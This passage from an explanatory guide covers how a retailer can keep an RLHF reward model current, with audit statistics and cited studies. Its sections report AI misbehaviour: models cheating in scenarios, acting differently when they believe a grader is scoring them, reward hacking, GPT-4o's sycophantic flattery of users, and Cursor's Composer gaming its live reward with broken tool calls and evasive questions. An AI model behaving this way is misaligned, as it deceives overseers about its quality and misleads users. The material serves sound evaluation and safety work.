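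The choice of starting model also matters. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports results from the security startup Gray Swan, which measured how often models cheated in 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but above 10% for models from Moonshot, Z.ai and Nvidia. Those three companies release open-weight models, the kind a retailer would probably train. If the starting model already cheats, comparing only its behaviour before and after training could make the result look acceptable.

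The retailer should run each prompt in two versions, one with an added line stating that an automatic grader will score the reply. A large difference in behaviour between the two versions is a warning, whichever version is worse. Qi and colleagues' model behaved badly mainly in the graded version, but other models may behave better when they think they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues, for example, saw GPT-5.5 recognise that a conflict between grader and user was a test, and side with the user. The ungraded prompts should look like real messages. The retailer shouldn't rely on the model's written reasoning to reveal its motives, because models can act on what they believe about a grader without mentioning it.

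Small samples can miss real changes. If bad replies rise from 5% to 10%, a test with 200 prompts has about an even chance of showing a statistically significant difference, while 500 prompts would usually show it. Running many tests raises the risk of false alarms. With 20 tests and the usual 5% threshold, at least one false alarm is likely even if nothing has changed, so the retailer should repeat any test that shows a decline, using new prompts.

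If the decline is real, the retailer can return to an earlier saved version or change the reward that caused it. It could also do as OpenAI did and replace 5% of its training prompts with varied situations that reward honesty. For a set of 5,000 customer questions, the support leads could review the 250 new prompts and their criteria in a few days.

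## Keeping a scorer current: how much human feedback must continue

A scorer that passes every check in January can give bad scores in June, even if nobody has changed it. This can happen for three reasons, and each needs a different fix.

| What has changed | The retailer's example | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The policy's replies | Training has produced long, apologetic replies unlike any the scorer was built on | Label recent replies, or give more weight to the old labels that still apply |
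| The house standard | The refund window shrinks from 30 days to 14, or the company wants fewer apologies | Edit the rubric, and relabel or discard comparisons that reflect the old standard |
| Customers and facts | A new courier uses different tracking messages, or customers start asking about product safety | Add new prompts, documents and criteria |

The policy changes only during training, so a company that trains once and stops no longer has to worry about the model's replies drifting away from the scorer. But rules, customers and facts keep changing for as long as the model is in use. For example, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen much less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus.

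When the refund window shrinks, the retailer should update the prompt, or the documents the model looks up, on the same day, because correcting the scorer doesn't by itself change what customers read. The retailer has to correct the scorer by the next training run, or sooner if it also uses the scorer to select or monitor live replies.

### Why accuracy falls as the policy changes

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why a scorer becomes less accurate as the language model trains. A reward model can't represent people's preferences perfectly, so it learns the best compromise for the replies in its training data. Those replies come from the language model before reinforcement learning. After the first update, the language model writes a slightly different mix of replies, for which a different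 compromise would be best. Even unlimited comparisons of the old replies wouldn't correct this mismatch.

The researchers correct for this without collecting new labels. They retrain the reward model on the old pairs, but give each pair a weight that depends on how likely the current policy is to write its two replies:

w = [π_now(A) / π_old(A)] × [π_now(B) / π_old(B)]

If the policy has become three times as likely to write reply A and half as likely to write reply B, the pair counts 1.5 times as much as before. The researchers then continue training the policy on the corrected scores, and can repeat the process. At each stage they measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original model, because the corrected reward model should be most accurate near the latest policy.

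In tests of the method, a larger reward model took the place of people. The table shows how often this model scored the policy's output higher than a reference answer.

| Task and policy | Standard training | With correction, three stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
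| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries but small for chat, which is closer to what the retailer needs. Much of the improvement may come from changing the KL penalty. In a separate set of single runs, standard training reached 59.6%. Moving the penalty's reference point while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain didn't require a corrected scorer.

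The weights were also very mild. Raw weights vary so much that they make training unstable, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001. A pair that had become a million times as likely would count only about 1% more. The probabilities of whole replies can change by far larger factors, so the weights have some effect. But the theory supports a much stronger correction than the experiments used.

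Reweighting can only emphasise comparisons that already exist. If none of the retailer's old pairs contains a reply with three apologies, reweighting them can't teach the reward model that three are too many. The method also works only if the old labels are still correct, so it doesn't help when the company changes its mind about apologies. And it needs pairs written by a known model, which rules out comparisons made from agents' edits.

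### New labels from people

The direct solution is to ask people to compare the policy's latest replies. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this roughly every week while training an early assistant, and used the new comparisons to update the reward model and the policy. Their reward model had been unreliable for the highest-scoring replies, of which it had seen few examples. Meta did something similar for Llama 2 in 2023, collecting comparisons in batches and training a succession of reward models as its chat model improved.

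Few experiments measure how much continued human feedback helps. In Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 test with real raters, it improved summaries but did not visibly improve style. That is mildly encouraging for a retailer that cares mainly about tone, although the models were far weaker than today's and the training didn't push them as hard.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied how to run the repeated rounds. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to simulate a human labeller, and a small policy with 410 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the simulated labeller compared the latest policy's replies to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy.

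Reward hacking decreased from round to round, but a little remained after the fourth. For most versions of the method, the gains became small after the third round. Training each reward model on the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the latest batch. The safest starting point for each new policy was the original SFT model. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy often kept bad behaviour learned from an early, weak reward model.

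The retailer can copy this by adding new comparisons to the old ones, retraining the reward model on all of them, and restarting the policy from its SFT version. However, the retailer's leads may change their standard, which Wolf and colleagues' simulated labeller never did. If they do, the retailer should remove comparisons that reward the abandoned style, or the reward model will learn a mixture of the old and new standards.

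People may also need to label much less if the training algorithm chooses what they compare. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind algorithm that updates the reward model and the policy as each new batch of choices arrives. It estimates the reward model's uncertainty and looks for comparisons that would reduce it. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched conventional training on 200,000 labels collected in advance.

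The algorithm differs from conventional training in several ways, so the tenfold saving can't be attributed to fresh labels alone. The researchers also expect a thousandfold saving with a million labels, but this is an extrapolation. The study gives the retailer another reason to have the leads compare the replies that are hardest for the scorer.

### Updating a scorer without new labels

Some newer methods try to keep the scorer current without people. The most developed one for rubrics, in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), addresses the problem that a rubric written in advance can't anticipate everything a policy will try. In one of the paper's examples, a rubric gives 9 points for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. An answer that says this gets full marks whether it adds an irrelevant fact about acidic conditions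 or the useful point that the test is specific to carbon dioxide.

At each training step, the method compares eight pairs of replies to the same prompt, each with one reply from the current policy and one from an earlier version. A language model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into new weighted criteria, and removes duplicates. This adds about eight criteria, and the judge scores the policy's replies on the expanded rubric.

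The researchers used the method to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared it with training on people's rubrics alone. They also tried adding the same set of general requirements to every rubric, as Viswanathan and colleagues had done with their checklists.

| Training signal | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
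| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| With fixed general requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| With criteria added during training | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Longer answers seem to account for most of the new criteria's large gain in the first column, judging by the second. After adjustment for length, training on the human-written rubrics alone brought no improvement on AlpacaEval, and the new criteria added 2.4 points. The fixed requirements, which cost almost nothing, did just as well on that measure. The new criteria have a clearer advantage on Arena-Hard, and they raised accuracy on the science test GPQA-Diamond from 36.2% to 38.1%. The retailer should probably try a few broad requirements first, and have its leads read any model-proposed criteria before using them for training.

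Reward models can also produce their own training data. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method called SAVE, in which the reward model scores a group of the policy's newest replies and predicts the average score for that prompt. The method treats replies that score well above the prediction as good examples and those that score well below it as bad ones, and discards unclear cases. The reward model then trains on these examples to separate good replies from bad ones more sharply.

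SAVE raised a reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. Further training on old preference data reached 76.4%, so less than a point of the improvement came from using fresh replies. A simpler version of SAVE, which used the group's actual average instead of a learned prediction, lowered accuracy to about 69%. On PPE Preference, the benchmark that most directly measures what people prefer, SAVE raised accuracy only from 68.4% to 68.6% with one policy and lowered it to 67.5% with another.

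Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, rely on the even simpler assumption that if training has improved the policy, its new reply to a prompt should usually be better than its old one. They label the new reply in each pair as the better one, remove pairs where the current reward model strongly disagrees, and train the reward model on the rest, mixed with some earlier data. They then use the updated reward model to train the policy again.

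The policy's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval rose from 23.1 to 54.1, compared with 47.2 for repeated DPO with a fixed reward model. The reward model's average on RewardBench rose from 84.7 to 87.0, but all of the net gain came from reasoning questions. Its accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly, from 99.4% to 98.2%. Shi and colleagues warn that quality could suffer if the rounds continue indefinitely. For example, if training has taught the retailer's policy to apologise three times, this method labels three apologies as better than one, and the next reward model learns to reward the mistake.

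### What a loop without people can't detect

In each of these methods, the standard ultimately comes from a model or from an assumption about what counts as progress. The loop can therefore make a scorer more consistent and find problems that a model recognises, but it can't check that standard against what the company wants. For example, *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), which improves rubrics using artificial pairs of replies, acknowledges that the language model comparing the replies may misjudge work it can't verify, such as complex code.

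A retailer's tracking data may show a parcel as delivered when the customer hasn't received it. A model that sees only this data can't tell that the reply "Your parcel has arrived" is wrong. It also can't infer from any number of replies that managers have decided to stop offering free returns. Software can detect that a rules document has changed and list the criteria that depend on it, but someone has to write the new rule first.

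Comparing old and new replies misses faults that both share. If neither mentions a remedy that the customer is entitled to, the comparison produces no criterion for it. Rezaei and colleagues forbid the model to add criteria that aren't based on one of the two replies. This keeps it from inventing requirements, but a support lead who knows the rules would notice the missing remedy.

Matters of taste are harder still. If customers have grown tired of cheerful replies, or the company's leads now find them insincere, a judge that has been rewarding cheerfulness will keep doing so. Using several judges helps only if at least one scores cheerful replies lower.

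### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

Customers could supply the missing human judgement, and their ratings cost almost nothing to collect. The best-known argument against relying on them comes from April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when training the GPT-4o update. It believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

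In OpenAI's tests before release, the automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

The trial with users was a weak check on the ratings because both measured whether people liked a reply at the time. If people enjoy agreement, an overly agreeable model does well in both training and the trial. A retailer that trains on satisfaction ratings therefore needs to test for something else, such as whether replies are correct and point out customers' mistakes.

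The episode doesn't isolate the effect of ratings, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment. The episode doesn't show that companies should ignore users, since user feedback was part of the monitoring that had made the problem clear by Sunday, two days after OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The retailer should likewise keep its previous model ready to use.

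OpenAI also promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when user trials look good. For the retailer, this would mean giving the support leads a veto over releases.

### Where live feedback has worked

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has trained two models on its users' behaviour. One is Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

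0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model gains by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor released a new version to users and collected the data for the next training step every 1.5 to 2 hours, so each update used feedback on the latest model. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer to dismiss.

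Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours, with automatic tests before each release. In live comparisons, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

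Composer also learned to exploit the live reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures. It noticed the second when monitoring showed that the number of edits was falling, and changed the reward. A support model could similarly learn to hand every difficult customer to a human agent if the retailer scores only the conversations that the model finishes itself.

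In Sequoia Capital's podcast transcript *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano explains that live training works only once a model is good, because people won't use a bad model and so won't give feedback on it. Each real request also produces only one attempt, whereas GRPO normally compares several attempts at the same prompt. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provided much of the computing infrastructure, adds that a mistake in live training affects a real user.

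Cursor's feedback is also better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up. Programmers can run the code, and they tend to delete it if it doesn't work. Customers usually can't test an explanation of the refund rules. For a retailer, the closest equivalent to a programmer keeping the code is probably a delayed result, such as whether the customer has to contact support again within 48 hours, which T-Tech measured in its trials. Low volume is another obstacle. If the retailer handles 10,000 conversations a month and a tenth of customers leave a rating, it gets only about 1,000 ratings to cover every kind of message.

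An Alibaba team used clicks from live traffic to choose a model's first training examples, but not as a reward. In *Quality Over Clicks*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained the model to suggest follow-up questions in a shopping assistant. They didn't reward clicks because a suggestion can attract them and still be misleading or impossible for the assistant to answer. Instead, during reinforcement learning, a judge scored each suggestion on whether the assistant could answer it, whether it was factually sound and whether it moved the conversation forward, and the team multiplied the three scores.

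The researchers then used live traffic to improve the system in two ways. They looked for customer messages on which the policy's suggestions received very different scores, and used these difficult cases for further training. They also added failures from real conversations to the examples in the judge's prompt, which updated the scorer without retraining it. Compared with an earlier version trained by GRPO, the final model increased chat activity by 6.81% and orders by 8.47%. The live tests show that a company can use customer conversations to improve a model without using customer reactions as the reward. They didn't include a model rewarded for clicks, so they don't show whether that model would have done worse.

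### How many replies to review

In a regular audit, people read a random sample of live replies. Suppose the support leads read 300 and find no critical errors, such as a promise that the rules forbid. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The retailer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. At 10,000 replies a month, that could still mean almost 100 critical errors.

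Detecting a change between two periods takes a larger sample. Let p₁ and p₂ be the error rates before and after, and p̄ their average. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the number of replies needed in each period is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 1% to 3%, this gives (0.388 + 0.166)² / 0.02², or about 770 replies in each period. At three minutes a reply, each audit takes 38 hours. With only 300 replies in each period, the retailer would have roughly a 40% chance of detecting the same rise.

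Much of that work is needed because the retailer doesn't know its earlier error rate precisely. After a year of audits, it might have good evidence that its normal rate is 1%. It could then review 300 replies a month and raise an alarm at seven or more critical errors. If the rate rose to 3%, the first audit would trigger the alarm about 80% of the time. If the rate stayed at 1%, the chance of a false alarm would be about 3% each month, or one every two and a half years on average. The leads could review 75 replies a week to notice a sudden failure sooner. A jump to 10% would produce seven or eight errors in the first week.

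An overall sample gives little information about rare messages. If 3% of customers are disputing a refund, a sample of 300 replies will include about nine to those customers, and finding no errors in those nine is compatible with an error rate as high as 28% on refund disputes. The retailer should review extra replies on subjects where errors are costly. It should also review some extra replies that scored very highly, because an error in one of those reveals a fault in the scorer. It should exclude all these extra replies from the overall error rate, because they aren't a random sample.

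The leads should mark the replies before they see the scores. The same audit then shows whether the scores still match the leads' marks, with no extra reading.

### Four ways to divide the work

The costs below assume three minutes for each reply or comparison, at $40 an hour. They leave out computing and engineering, which can be the largest expense in a live system like Cursor's.

| Approach | Human cost | Speed of correction | Typical failure |
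| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen scorer | None | Only after complaints, or when someone happens to notice | It keeps rewarding an old rule or an exploited habit |
| Scheduled audit (300 replies a month) | 15 hours, or $600 a month | Usually finds a large rise within a month or two, but fixes nothing by itself | The team reports the problem and never repairs the scorer |
| Audit that triggers relabelling | The same, plus about $1,000 for each 500 new comparisons | A few weeks after the alarm | It misses gradual changes and anything the audit doesn't measure |
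| Continuous collection (500 comparisons a week) | About 108 hours, or $4,300 a month | Days, or hours if the labels come from users | The standard drifts towards whatever labellers or users happen to like |

A frozen scorer is reasonable for a single short training run if people still check the model's replies afterwards. It is also reasonable for a rule that code can check, as long as the code reads the current rule from a document.

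For a company like the retailer, relabelling only when an audit finds a problem looks like the best value. In a quiet month it costs about a seventh as much as continuous collection, and the evidence doesn't suggest that weekly comparisons of tone would be worth the extra cost. The trigger could be seven critical errors in 300 replies, or a fall of more than 0.1 in the scorer's kappa with the leads. A change to the company rules should trigger an immediate review.

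After an alarm, the leads should first find out what has changed. If a rule is out of date, editing one criterion may be enough, and buying 500 comparisons would waste money. If customers are asking about something new, the retailer needs prompts and criteria for that subject. New comparisons are most useful when the rules and customers have not changed but the scorer now gives higher scores to replies the leads dislike.

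Collecting feedback continuously makes more sense when a company retrains its model every few days or has feedback that is hard to fake, as Cursor does. Even then, someone should regularly compare the newest model with a much older one, because if each version is only slightly more flattering than the last, comparisons between neighbouring versions may never show a problem.
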